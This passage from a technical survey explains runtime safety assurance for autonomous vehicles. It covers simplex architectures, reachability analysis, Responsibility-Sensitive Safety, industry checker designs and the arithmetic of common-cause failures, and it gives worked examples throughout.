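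Sha adds three conditions on the software: faults in the unverified controller must not corrupt the fallback or the architecture around it, the fallback must run on time, and it must work correctly despite all the faults the engineers have assumed. These conditions overlap with the independence ISO 26262 requires when developers split a requirement between a planner and a checker.

A physical failure can change how a system responds to commands, so a fallback designed for the intact system may no longer work (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, *RSimplex*). For instance, a car with a burst tyre may not stop within the distance that the decision logic calculates. *RSimplex* extends simplex to cover physical and software failures that happen together.

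### Checking the fallback's plan while driving

In classic simplex, developers verify the fallback before the system goes into service. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is often difficult. If the system's equations and limits are linear, engineers can calculate both the fallback and the decision logic with a standard method, but there is no direct method for nonlinear systems such as a steering car. One recent attempt at the problem, *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), deals with systems that switch between several sets of linear equations.

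Black-Box Simplex avoids the problem by checking the fallback's plan instead of the fallback. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The planner proposes one command.
2. The fallback extends it into a complete backup plan, which might be the planner's command for 0.1 seconds and then braking to a stop.
3. The decision logic simulates the whole plan and checks that the system stays safe throughout and forever afterwards.
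4. If the plan passes, the decision logic stores it and executes its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the system executes the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

The induction works as before, with "the stored plan is safe" in place of "the car is in *R*". Safety now holds even if both the planner and the fallback are wrong, or if a check is late. But a decision logic that rejected everything would also satisfy the proof, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem, which shows that the planner stays in control all the time if its commands are always recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision logic accepts every safe plan.

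Black-Box Simplex was tested in two simulations. In the first, 12 robots crossed to opposite sides of a circle. The decision logic rejected ten proposals, all the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a required minimum of 1.7. In the second, groups of F-16 aircraft flew towards a common centre, with neural networks trained for collision avoidance as the fallback. When the networks controlled three aircraft directly, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. In a test with 15 aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet.

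In the four-aircraft test, the networks alone were safe, but they kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. With Black-Box Simplex the minimum was 1,600 feet, so the aircraft made much smaller detours. These guarantees hold for a simulated aircraft whose behaviour the decision logic could predict exactly. The robot tests also included uncertain positions and disturbances, and the check took about two milliseconds. In traffic, a car's decision logic would have to predict what other people will do for as long as the backup plan lasts, and those predictions would be much less certain.

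### Returning control and retraining the planner

The original Simplex architecture disabled the advanced controller after a dangerous command until someone switched it back on. That is reasonable in a factory, but it would make a car stop in the road every time its planner made a mistake. If control returns to the planner too readily, though, the car may alternate rapidly between planner and fallback.

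Phan and colleagues propose two rules for returning control to the neural planner. Under the first, the system simulates the planner for a limited time ahead and switches back once the simulation predicts no further intervention. Under the second, it switches back once its state is well inside the recoverable set. While the fallback is in control, the neural planner keeps proposing actions, but the system does not execute them. It adds each dangerous proposal to the training data with a large penalty and retrains the planner.

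Their simulated rover navigated among 12 obstacles from 10,000 random starting points, and the fallback had to take over in 456 runs. This produced about 71,000 retraining updates. In tests without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, retraining reduced the number of runs with a dangerous command from 100 to 8 and increased the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. After the first 20,000 updates, the planner gave fewer dangerous commands than before retraining, but more of its runs timed out. In a second test, a deliberately undertrained controller for an insulin pump reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

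A further experiment, on an inverted pendulum, is relevant to planners trained behind a safety filter. In one version, the filter replaced each dangerous action with a safe one, and training continued with the replacement. In the other, training penalised the dangerous action itself. When the researchers removed the filter, controllers trained the first way took a dangerous action in every test run, while those trained the second way took none in 1,000 runs. The first controllers had probably never learned the consequences of dangerous actions, because the filter had always prevented them.

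Retraining the planner on the road leaves the safety proof valid, but it may invalidate the safety case's earlier measurements of how often the fallback intervenes.

### Computing every reachable position

Reachability analysis computes a region that contains every state the system could reach during a given period, assuming limits on measurement errors and disturbances. If none of those states is dangerous, no combination of errors and disturbances within the limits can cause a collision during that period. A single simulation shows only what happens under one set of conditions.

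In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) used this method to decide when to switch controllers on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Twenty times a second, the decision logic computes a chain of boxes enclosing the positions the car could reach in the next second if it kept its current command. It also computes boxes for other cars, assuming they keep their speed and direction. If the car's boxes overlap with an obstacle, a wall or another car's boxes, a cautious controller that steers for the largest gap takes over. The original controller regains control only after it has proposed safe commands for 1.5 seconds.

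The first boxes are coarse and too large. The program keeps halving the time step and recomputing them until its 25 milliseconds run out, which eliminates some false alarms. Because the computer did not run a real-time operating system, the check missed under 3% of its deadlines in simulation and at most 0.03% on the car's own hardware.

The researchers ran each configuration five times in simulation, for a minute each time. The table shows four of the configurations with obstacles on the track.

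| Controller | Cars on the track | Speed | Runs with a collision, without the switch | Runs with a collision, with the switch | Commands judged safe, with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 2 | 1.0 m/s | 100% | 0% | 74% |
| Camera-based neural network | 3 | 1.5 m/s | 100% | 0% | 19% |
| Camera-based neural network | 2 | 1.5 m/s | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| Gap follower | 2 | 0.5 m/s | 0% | 100% | 17% |

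With the switch, the path follower had no collisions in any of its 12 configurations. The neural network improved in most of its configurations but still crashed in several. Musau and colleagues had not verified their fallback, so the safety proof does not apply, and these crashes illustrate that an unverified fallback can help without preventing every collision.

In the last row, the switch made a safe controller crash in every run. The fallback drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops if an obstacle comes within half a metre, so the other car, moving at 0.5 m/s, may have run into it. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why there were no collisions at 1 m/s, where the fallback also intervened often.

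The four designs differ mainly in what the developers have to trust.

| Design | What developers must trust | What the decision logic checks | When the planner regains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic simplex | Fallback, decision logic, model of the system | The next state is in a recoverable set | Originally, when a person re-enables it |
| Black-Box Simplex | Decision logic, model of the system | The complete backup plan is safe | As soon as a new plan passes |
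| Neural Simplex | Fallback, decision logic, model of the system | The next state is in a recoverable set | When another intervention is unlikely soon |
| Real-time reachability | Fallback, decision logic, models of the car and other road users | No reachable position in the next second is dangerous | After a period of safe proposals |

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

All these designs must assume something about what other drivers might do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving technology company Mobileye, makes that assumption explicit. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car surrounded by others on a busy road can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. The paper therefore aims for a weaker guarantee, that the car never causes a collision and can compensate for reasonable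 mistakes by others.

The rule for following another car comes from a worst case in which the car in front, travelling at speed *v*_f, suddenly brakes at its maximum rate *b*_max. The car behind, travelling at speed *v*_r, might accelerate at rate *a* during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*_min.

1. During the response time, the rear car travels *v*_r·ρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches the speed *v*_r + *a*ρ.
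2. It then needs up to (*v*_r + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*_min) to stop.
3. The front car stops after *v*_f² / (2*b*_max).
4. The gap has to cover the difference:

*d*_min = *v*_r·ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*_min) − *v*_f² / (2*b*_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The formula compares only the final stopping points, which is enough if *b*_min is smaller than *b*_max. If the rear car braked harder than the front car, they could collide before either had stopped.

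Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time and then brake at 4 m/s², while the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car travels 25 metres. The minimum distance between them is therefore about 40 metres, which takes two seconds to cover at 20 m/s.

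The result depends heavily on the parameters. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s², the minimum falls to 22 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the values should come from discussions with regulators, which seems right, because the values determine how much danger the rule allows.

When the gap is too small, the rear car must perform what RSS calls the proper response, which here means braking at *b*_min or harder. This is a simplex design in which the distance formula is the decision logic and the proper response is the fallback. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) proves the rule with KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems. The core of the proof is a recoverable set, meaning that in every cycle the rear car's possible stopping point lies behind the front car's.

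They also cover two cars approaching each other in one lane, each of which might accelerate before it brakes. If both are travelling at 10 m/s on a street narrowed by parked vans, and the other parameters stay the same, the cars need about 41 metres between them.

The proof covers idealised cars on a lane modelled as straight. To check whether it applies to a real drive, Strauss and Mitsch generate monitors that compare successive measurements with the motion the model allows. If they don't match, the proof no longer covers the situation. However, a warning that the brakes are weaker than the model assumed may arrive when the car is already too close.

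### Wrong perception and hidden people

The decision logic checks plans against sensor data, so a pedestrian who is missing from the object list never causes it to reject a plan. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the complete state of the system, but they acknowledge that reconstructing a partly hidden state is error-prone.

If engineers can bound the error, they can build that bound into the check. With a possible error of one metre, the vehicle in the worked example can rely on only 19.5 metres of road, and the decision logic immediately rejects holding speed. This method works for imprecise distances but not for objects that the sensors miss.

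To guard against missed objects, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent sensing systems, each able to detect any object. Suppose each system fails dangerously in one hour out of 100,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of one system's failures also disable the other, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the paper's target rate of one fatality per billion hours.

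The car can also estimate how much to trust its current perception. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a method for doing this with a neural object detector in automated valet parking, where one hazard is a pedestrian hidden by an object. The method combines evidence about the detector's training and testing with current fog, rain and light into a confidence score that changes as the car drives. It also uses simulation results to learn rules for the conditions in which the system is safe. The published rules need careful reading because one excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above 57 km/h in overlapping conditions.

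In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend simplex for vehicles that use large general-purpose models. They want perception to pass its uncertainty to the monitor and to report "unknown" when it cannot interpret a scene, so that the monitor does not treat a guess as a fact. They also list faulty scene descriptions as an open problem.

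Areas hidden from the sensors need different treatment, because the sensors may be working perfectly. Decision logic that checks only listed objects would accept any speed past the parked van. The engineers can make it assume that someone behind the van is about to step out. With the warning distance and response time from the earlier example, it then rejects 35 km/h and accepts 28 km/h.

Much of the safety argument then depends on the assumption about where people might appear. If engineers assumed that somebody could step out directly in front of the bumper, no speed above zero would be recoverable, and the car could never pass a parked vehicle. They therefore have to exclude some possibilities, and the safety case has to justify those exclusions.

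### When other drivers break the assumptions

RSS assumes a maximum braking rate for the front car, but a front car that hits a stationary lorry stops almost at once. With the 40-metre gap from the example, a rear car that brakes at only 4 m/s² hits the front car at about 51 km/h. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in time. The proper response sets only a minimum braking rate, so a car that always used the minimum would comply with RSS and still have an avoidable collision.

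Musau and colleagues discuss a more general version of the problem. If another vehicle swerves suddenly into the car's path, every available action may lead to a collision. Ruling out such situations would require predictions over an unlimited time, but a longer prediction horizon makes them rarer. When the researchers lengthened theirs considerably in later experiments, the remaining collisions disappeared, but the fallback was in control much more of the time.

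Under RSS, the car is not responsible for such a crash. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) lists two advantages of this approach: the car does not have to guess other people's intentions, and after a collision investigators can assign responsibility to whoever failed to make the proper response. But a safety case has to show that there is no unreasonable risk, and the injuries are the same whoever is to blame. An RSS proof supports the claim that the car does not cause certain collisions. The developers still need evidence about how often other people's mistakes lead to injuries and how well the car reduces those injuries.

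### The cost of needless intervention

Each extra allowance for error makes the decision logic reject more safe actions. Musau and colleagues measured this by increasing the uncertainty in their model of the car. With no uncertainty, the neural network was in control 80% of the time. With 30% uncertainty in the parameters, the area that the car might reach was about eight times as large, and the network's share fell to 45%. When the car also had to estimate its own position from sensor data, 45% uncertainty left the network in control only 1.6% of the time. The fallback is then driving almost all the time, so there is little benefit in having a learned planner.

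Needless braking can also cause rear-end crashes. Say the car is doing 20 m/s, and a human driver follows 20 metres behind, takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the fallback brakes at 8 m/s², the driver would need a gap of 28 metres to avoid a crash, so they hit the car. If it brakes at 4 m/s², the driver stops with room to spare.

Gentle braking, however, makes the recoverable set smaller. In the first worked example, if the fallback braked at 4 m/s², the car would need 29.6 metres of clear road to be allowed to hold its speed, instead of 20.25. It would have to slow down earlier, and the fallback would intervene more often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly warn that overly defensive driving confuses human drivers and blocks traffic.

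Developers can make the check more precise, as Musau and colleagues do by refining their boxes. Another option is to improve the planner so that it seldom needs correction, which is the purpose of retraining in Neural Simplex. Developers can also keep several fallbacks and use the gentlest one that is still safe, but then they have to verify every fallback and the rule for choosing between them.

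### When stopping is dangerous

The simplest safety proofs assume that a stationary car is permanently safe. This is roughly true on a quiet street but false in a motorway lane, on a level crossing or just beyond a blind bend. These proofs hold only because the engineers left those dangers out of the list of unsafe states.

If they add "stationary in a motorway lane" to the list, emergency braking no longer qualifies as a fallback on a motorway. The recoverable set shrinks to the states from which the car can still reach the hard shoulder or an exit. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a plan of this kind, in which the car steers to the side of the road and then stops. The F-16s they study cannot stop in flight, so the first backup plan is for each aircraft to circle forever, and later plans end with the aircraft flying straight and moving apart.

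A fallback that pulls over has to find a gap, change lanes and predict the traffic behind, so it needs many of the abilities that made the planner hard to verify. Black-Box Simplex helps because nobody has to prove this fallback correct in advance. But its decision logic would have to establish that the whole manoeuvre, lasting perhaps ten seconds, is safe against everything the surrounding drivers might reasonably do. In dense traffic there may be no plan that passes this test, and the car must then either stop in its lane or make a lane change that it cannot prove safe.

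## Independent checkers in production vehicles, and checkers that are themselves learned

Decision logic can reject a dangerous trajectory only if it detects the danger. Several companies now describe an onboard checker that monitors the main planner, and some of these checkers contain neural networks. The safety case has to show that the checker does not fail at the same time as the planner. If the checker is learned, the safety case also has to show that it is as trustworthy as decision logic must be in a simplex architecture.

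### What the companies describe

The table separates published designs from claims for which the company's own statements are still the only evidence. Waymo and Amazon's Zoox run robotaxis. Mobileye and NVIDIA supply technology to carmakers. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are the best-known advocates of end-to-end driving.

| Company | Published design | Claim without published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox | A collision checker with its own perception software | The whole system is "significantly safer" than human drivers |
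| Mobileye | A rule for combining three subsystems, with a proof | The subsystems fail independently |
| NVIDIA | A rule-based stack beside an end-to-end planner | The rule-based stack keeps the car within defined safety limits |
| Waymo | A learned layer that checks every trajectory | The layer is independent of the planner |
| Wayve | A "safety expert sub-system" in a diagram | An end-to-end design can be safe by design |
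| Waabi | One model trained end to end | The model is "verifiable" and "fully interpretable" |
| Tesla | One end-to-end network that uses only cameras | Good judgement is easier to learn from data than to write as rules |

Zoox gives the clearest account of separation. Zoox (2026) says its checker uses "its own perception and algorithms" to determine whether the planned trajectory is safe or it should intervene. Zoox's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026) adds that this Collision Avoidance System processes raw data from the vehicle's sensors with a mixture of geometric algorithms and deep learning. The perception software is therefore separate, but the sensors are apparently shared. The advertisement also describes the system as detecting imminent collisions along the car's path. Such a system would brake when a pedestrian appears from behind the parked van, but it might not intervene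 when the car approaches the van at 35 km/h.

Zoox combines the risks from driving software, hardware and operations into one estimate of miles per collision, injury and fatality. The Next Web (2026) points out that the company does not give its fleet's figure or define "significantly safer". Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) adds that the framework is the company's own method, not an independent certification.

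Mobileye's scheme generalises the majority vote. When three sensors disagree about whether to brake, the car can follow the two that agree, but three systems may each place the lane somewhere different, leaving no majority. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Mobileye's 2024 presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, therefore assigns three roles. The primary system proposes a lane, the guardian checks whether it is valid, and the fallback supplies its own lane if the guardian rejects the first. Mobileye applies the same arrangement to whole trajectories.

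Suppose each of the three fails with probability ε in a given hour, independently of the others. The combined output is wrong in two cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability at most ε².
- The guardian rejects the primary and the fallback is wrong. A rejection means that either the primary or the guardian has failed, so this has probability at most 2ε².

The total is at most 3ε², so if each system fails once in 1,000 hours, the combination fails about once in 330,000 hours. This assumes that the systems fail independently, which Mobileye states openly. It separates a camera subsystem from a radar and lidar subsystem, and treats the probability that both miss an object as the product of their individual probabilities of missing it.

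NVIDIA's design, which combines an end-to-end planner with a "parallel classical safety stack", is on the road in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a Level 2 vehicle whose driver supervises it and remains responsible. NVIDIA describes the stack's guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions. The technology writer Ksenia Se, who rode in the car with NVIDIA's Ali Kani, gives an example in which the learned planner finds a gap and proposes a right turn on red, and the classical stack blocks the turn because the rules forbid it there.

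Tech Defused reports a somewhat different arrangement, in which a "policy and safety evaluator" determines which of two complete driving stacks is active. A safety case for a veto must show that it catches bad trajectories, and one for a selector must also show that the stack it switches to is the better one at that moment. NVIDIA (2026) plans to run robotaxis with Uber in Los Angeles and San Francisco from the first half of 2027, with no driver to catch a danger that both stacks miss.

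Waymo's checker is the most relevant to this question because it is learned. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described a "separate, AI-based safety system" that tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. It uses reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", and Waymo calls it a "hard backstop". That description can fit a limit on braking force, but not a judgement about whether a cyclist will swerve, which depends on a prediction.

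The decoder in Waymo's foundation model produces both the trajectories and the "signals for trajectory validation". If the checker relies heavily on those signals, an error in the decoder could corrupt both the plan and the check. Waymo does not explain how much the checker relies on them. None of these companies' descriptions gives the rate at which a checker misses dangerous trajectories.

### Can anyone assure an end-to-end planner?

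Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that end-to-end planners without a separate check "are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). The company's main objection is that engineers cannot easily establish how the network reaches a decision. Axios also notes that Waymo has a commercial interest, because the standards it wants the industry to adopt favour a company with years of testing.

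Mobileye makes two more specific objections. One is that a network trained to imitate people learns to roll through stop signs as they do. This objection is weaker against a planner that also learns from rewards.

The second objection comes from a small mathematical model with three sensors, each wrong with probability ε. Two give simple signals, like radar and lidar, and the third gives a signal that is hard to learn, like a camera. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz show that training a separate network for each sensor and taking a majority vote easily reduces the error to order ε². Training one network on all three sensors together leaves the error at ε for roughly *T*/ε steps, where *T* is the time needed to learn the camera alone. If ε is one in 1,000, that is 1,000 times as long as learning the camera alone. The likely reason is that the network quickly learns to rely on the simple sensors,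 and afterwards the camera improves its answer only in the rare examples where they are wrong.

The result shows that end-to-end training can fail to make use of a sensor. But every variable in the model is either +1 or −1, and a developer could avoid the problem by first training the camera branch separately. Mobileye itself uses an end-to-end output as one of its redundant components.

Advocates of end-to-end driving reply that hand-built structure also has drawbacks. Understanding AI quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, who acknowledges that modular software was much easier to debug but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve argues, according to IoT Insider, that written rules become brittle in situations their writers never imagined. But in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall,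 rejects the idea that developers can just add more data "and hope that hallucinations go away". He wants an architecture that is both end-to-end and functionally safe.

Waabi, which develops driverless trucks and robotaxis, takes a position between the two camps. In Autonomous Vehicle International, its founder criticised "black box" AI as neither explainable nor verifiable. But Waabi also advertises "a single, verifiable end-to-end AI model" and calls its system "fully interpretable". An assessor would want evidence for these claims. One useful test would be to alter an intermediate output, such as a pedestrian's predicted path, and measure whether the trajectory changes as the system's explanation implies.

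End-to-end and modular planners are closer than their developers' marketing suggests, because the simplex proof works for any planner and a checker can therefore guard either kind. An end-to-end planner may not provide a list of objects for the checker to reuse, in which case the developers have to build separate perception. That is expensive but makes the check more independent. Waymo's explicit object list is easier to inspect, but developers may be tempted to reuse it in the checker, which would make the check less independent.

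A checker cannot catch every planning error, because some have no agreed definition. Mobileye gives the example of a residential road lined with parked vehicles, where the safest speed is a crawl that no human driver would choose. Observers will agree on whether a pedestrian is present but may disagree about the right speed. The modular design has a modest advantage here, because engineers can see whether a wrong speed came from a missed object or a poor decision.

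### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose a planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses one such mistake in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an unguarded failure occurs at a rate of

(1/10,000) × (1/1,000) = 1 in 10 million hours

Now suppose a share *b* of the planner's failures has a cause that also blinds the checker, while the checker misses the rest at its usual rate *m*. The share of planner failures that gets through is

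*b* + (1 − *b*)·*m*

With *b* at 5% and *m* at 0.1%, this is 5.1%. An unguarded failure then occurs about once in 196,000 hours, 51 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

| Planner failures that also blind the checker | Hours per unguarded failure, checker otherwise misses 1 in 1,000 | Hours per unguarded failure, checker otherwise misses 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
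| 0.1% | 5,000,000 | 910,000 |
| 1% | 910,000 | 503,000 |
| 5% | 196,000 | 168,000 |
| 20% | 49,800 | 48,100 |

In the 5% row, a checker that is ten times better at catching ordinary mistakes lengthens the interval by only a sixth. Even a checker that caught every ordinary mistake would extend it only to 200,000 hours. A developer in that position would gain more from looking for the shared cause than from improving the checker's accuracy.

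Failures with a shared cause are much harder to measure than accuracy. To show with 95% confidence that the checker misses fewer than one planner failure in 1,000, the developer needs to test it on about 3,000 planner failures, and it must catch them all. If the planner fails once every 10,000 hours, collecting that many failures on the road would take 30 million hours. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles amount to about 8 million hours at an average of 25 mph.

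Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence in their formula for a majority vote among three sensing subsystems. If each fails with probability at most *p*, the vote fails with probability at most

3·*c*·*p*²

where *c* is 1 for independent failures and grows as failures coincide. Their reason for splitting the system is that direct testing is hopeless: it would take more than a billion hours, the equivalent of recording 3.3 million cars for a year. With *c* at 1, a target of one failure per billion hours requires each subsystem to fail no more than once in 55,000 hours, which a company can test. With *c* at 100 the figure is 550,000 hours. But tests of the separate subsystems do not reveal *c*. Estimating it requires joint failures, and the system exists to make those rare.

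*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a fallback layer behind a learned planner in simulation. The layer rejected trajectories that left the drivable surface, ran into obstacles or other road users' predicted paths, or needed impossible steering. Collisions fell by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, while overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. The reduction in collisions is large for a simple layer, but it is a factor of 20, compared with the factor of 1,000 in the example above, and would turn one failure in 10,000 hours into one in 200,000. Some of the remaining collisions may have been other drivers' fault, so the layer could be better than this suggests.

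### Where shared failures come from

Shared sensors are the most obvious source of common-cause failures. Glare or a dirty lens can hide the same pedestrian from two perception programs that use the same camera, however different their code is. Using different kinds of sensor helps, which is why Mobileye separates cameras from radar and lidar, but heavy rain can degrade all three. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists common causes among the defeaters for any design with a monitor, giving as examples dependence on one external system, such as GPS, and different sensors that perform poorly in the same situations.

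Training data can produce the same effect without any shared hardware. If the recordings contain few children stepping out between vans, a planner and a safety network trained on those recordings will both be unreliable in that situation, even if their architectures differ. Shared labels are as harmful, because if an automatic labelling program misses people in wheelchairs, both networks learn to miss them.

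Foundation models extend the problem to the testing process. Waymo adapts one foundation model into large driver, simulator and critic models, then trains a smaller model to imitate each. A gap in the original model could therefore affect the driver, the simulated tests and the critic that reviews the results. An assessor should therefore give extra weight to Waymo's other evidence, including closed-course tests and road driving.

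Giving the checker its own perception system can cause unnecessary stops. *The Safety Shell* (2023) points out in a comparison of checker designs that two different perception systems disagree often, mostly about things that do not matter. Each disagreement can make the car switch to its fallback and stop. One solution is to pass the checker's detections to the planner as well, so that the planner already avoids anything the checker would reject. This eliminates most stops for objects that do not exist, but it risks intertwining the development of the two systems. Engineers who tune them until they agree may also remove the differences that made the second one useful.

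Developers can test for shared causes of failure by erasing a pedestrian from one sensor's data, or adding fog to every sensor's data, and counting how often the planner and the checker fail together. These tests estimate *b* only for the causes the developers thought to try.

### Proving bounds on a network's output

If the checker is itself a network, its developers also need evidence that it rejects what it should. Zheng and colleagues warn that applying formal verification directly to large foundation models raises severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend concentrating proofs on components whose correct behaviour engineers can specify. A small safety network with a few physical inputs fits that description well.

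The simplest method calculates lower and upper limits for every number in the network, layer by layer. If a layer has weights *W* and offsets *b*, and its inputs lie within *r* of a centre *c*, its outputs lie within |*W*|·*r* of *W·c* + *b*. Most networks then replace negative values with zero, and the calculation does the same to the limits. If the lower limit of the final danger score is above the rejection threshold, the network rejects every input in the input range.

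Take a toy checker with two inputs scaled from 0 to 1, the speed *x*₁ and the warning distance *x*₂:

*D* = 2·max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5)

The developers want the checker to reject every case with a speed between 0.6 and 0.8 and a warning distance between 0.2 and 0.4. Over these ranges, the first bracket is at least 0.2 and the second at least 0.3, so *D* is at least 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, this proves that the checker rejects all of the infinitely many combinations.

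With a threshold of 0.8, the proof fails even though the true minimum is 0.9. The calculation is too pessimistic because it uses a warning distance of 0.4 in one bracket and 0.2 in the other. Dividing the distances into four narrower ranges raises the bound to 0.85, and the proof succeeds. However, the number of cases grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing every input's range into four gives about 1,000 cases for five inputs and about 10⁶⁰ for a hundred.

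In a well-known 2017 demonstration, Guy Katz and colleagues applied a more exact method, Reluplex, to 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. The program proved many of the required properties and found inputs that violated others. Verification competitions have since included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the properties concern small changes to the pixels of particular images, and nobody can define a situation such as "a child is about to step out" as a range of pixel values.

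For the parked van, it would be useful to prove that the checker rejects every speed above 30 km/h when the warning distance is under 10 metres. The proof would hold for all such inputs, including those a planner's search is most likely to find. It would assume that the measured distance is right and that the car's computer performs the same arithmetic as the verified network.

### Neural barrier functions

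A proof about one decision does not show that the car stays safe over time. A barrier function *B*(*s*) does this by assigning each state a safety margin, with two conditions:

1. *B*(*s*) is negative in every unsafe state.
2. Whenever *B*(*s*) ≥ 0, some action *a* keeps *B*(*f*(*s*, *a*, *w*)) ≥ (1 − κ)·*B*(*s*) for every disturbance *w*.

Here *f* gives the next state, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that the car may use up in one cycle. The states with *B* ≥ 0 form a recoverable set, so the earlier proof by induction applies.

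For a car approaching an obstacle, *B* can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. In the earlier example of a car at 15 m/s with 20.5 metres of clear road, the margin is 1.75 metres. If κ is 0.5, at least 0.875 metres must remain after a tenth of a second. Holding speed would leave only 0.25 metres, so the checker rejects it, while braking at 2.5 m/s² leaves just enough. The checker begins to slow the car before full braking becomes necessary.

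Nobody can write down such a formula for a junction full of cyclists, so researchers train a network to represent *B*. They sample states and penalise the network wherever it violates a condition. Finding no violations among the samples is only test evidence. To prove that the conditions hold, they have to bound the network's output together with the equations of motion over the whole state space, and retrain whenever they find a counterexample.

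The largest demonstrations rely on simulation instead of an exhaustive proof for each trained network. Zengyi Qin and colleagues reported in 2021 that barrier functions and controllers trained with eight simulated agents also worked with up to 1,024, because each agent considers only its neighbours. This is encouraging evidence about scale, but exhaustive proofs have mostly covered systems with a handful of state variables. Both kinds of result assume a correct model of how the vehicles move and a limit on disturbances, which in traffic include other people's decisions.

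### Learned reachability with statistical guarantees

Reachability can also supply the largest possible recoverable set. Let ℓ(*s*) be the distance to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative in a collision. The value of a state is the smallest distance that occurs from then on, if the car drives as well as possible against the worst disturbances:

*V*(*s*) = min{ ℓ(*s*), max over *a* of min over *w* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*, *w*)) }

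A positive *V* means the car can avoid a collision whatever happens within the assumed limits. Unlike the value networks that rank trajectories, *V* does not average over outcomes, so an unlikely collision affects it as much as a likely one.

Traditional methods compute *V* and store it on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 100 million entries for four variables and 10¹⁸ for nine. A neural network can approximate *V* without a grid. In 2021 Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin demonstrated this with DeepReach on a three-vehicle collision problem with nine state variables and a problem with ten state variables involving two vehicles in a narrow passage.

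The network's errors could make an unsafe state look safe. Albert Lin and Bansal addressed this in 2023 with a statistical correction, which they tested on rocket landing and on collision avoidance between several vehicles. The basic version works as follows:

1. Choose a margin δ, and treat a state as safe only if the network's estimate is at least δ.
2. Draw *N* random states that pass this test, and simulate the learned driving strategy from each.
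3. If none ends in a collision, then with confidence 1 − η the share of such states that do is at most ε, provided that (1 − ε)^*N* ≤ η.

About 13,800 simulations are enough for a share of one in 1,000 and a confidence of 99.9999%. This number does not depend on how many variables the system has, which makes the method attractive for traffic.

The guarantee has three limits. It applies to states drawn at random, but a planner that searches among 64 candidates may favour states that the network overrates. A car that checks its state ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so one wrong state in 1,000 could mean dozens of wrong clearances an hour if driving resembled the random sample. The simulations may also miss the worst disturbances, because they include only those that the developers' method finds.

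### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration adjusts a network's threshold using examples that played no part in training. The developers collect *n* dangerous trajectories and list the network's danger estimates from lowest to highest. To keep the miss rate below α, they calculate

*k* = α·(*n* + 1), rounded down

and reject every new trajectory whose estimate is at least as high as the *k*-th lowest on the list. If the new trajectory comes from the same source as the others, its estimate is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The probability that it falls below the *k*-th place is therefore at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is no more than α. The argument needs no assumption about the network's size or design.

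For the miss rate of one in 1,000 used earlier, *n* has to be at least 999. With exactly 999 examples, *k* is 1, and the threshold is the lowest estimate on the list. If the network gave one of those dangerous trajectories an estimate of 0.02, the checker must reject every trajectory with an estimate of 0.02 or higher, and the car may hardly move. Conformal calibration limits only the misses, so the number of false alarms depends on the quality of the network.

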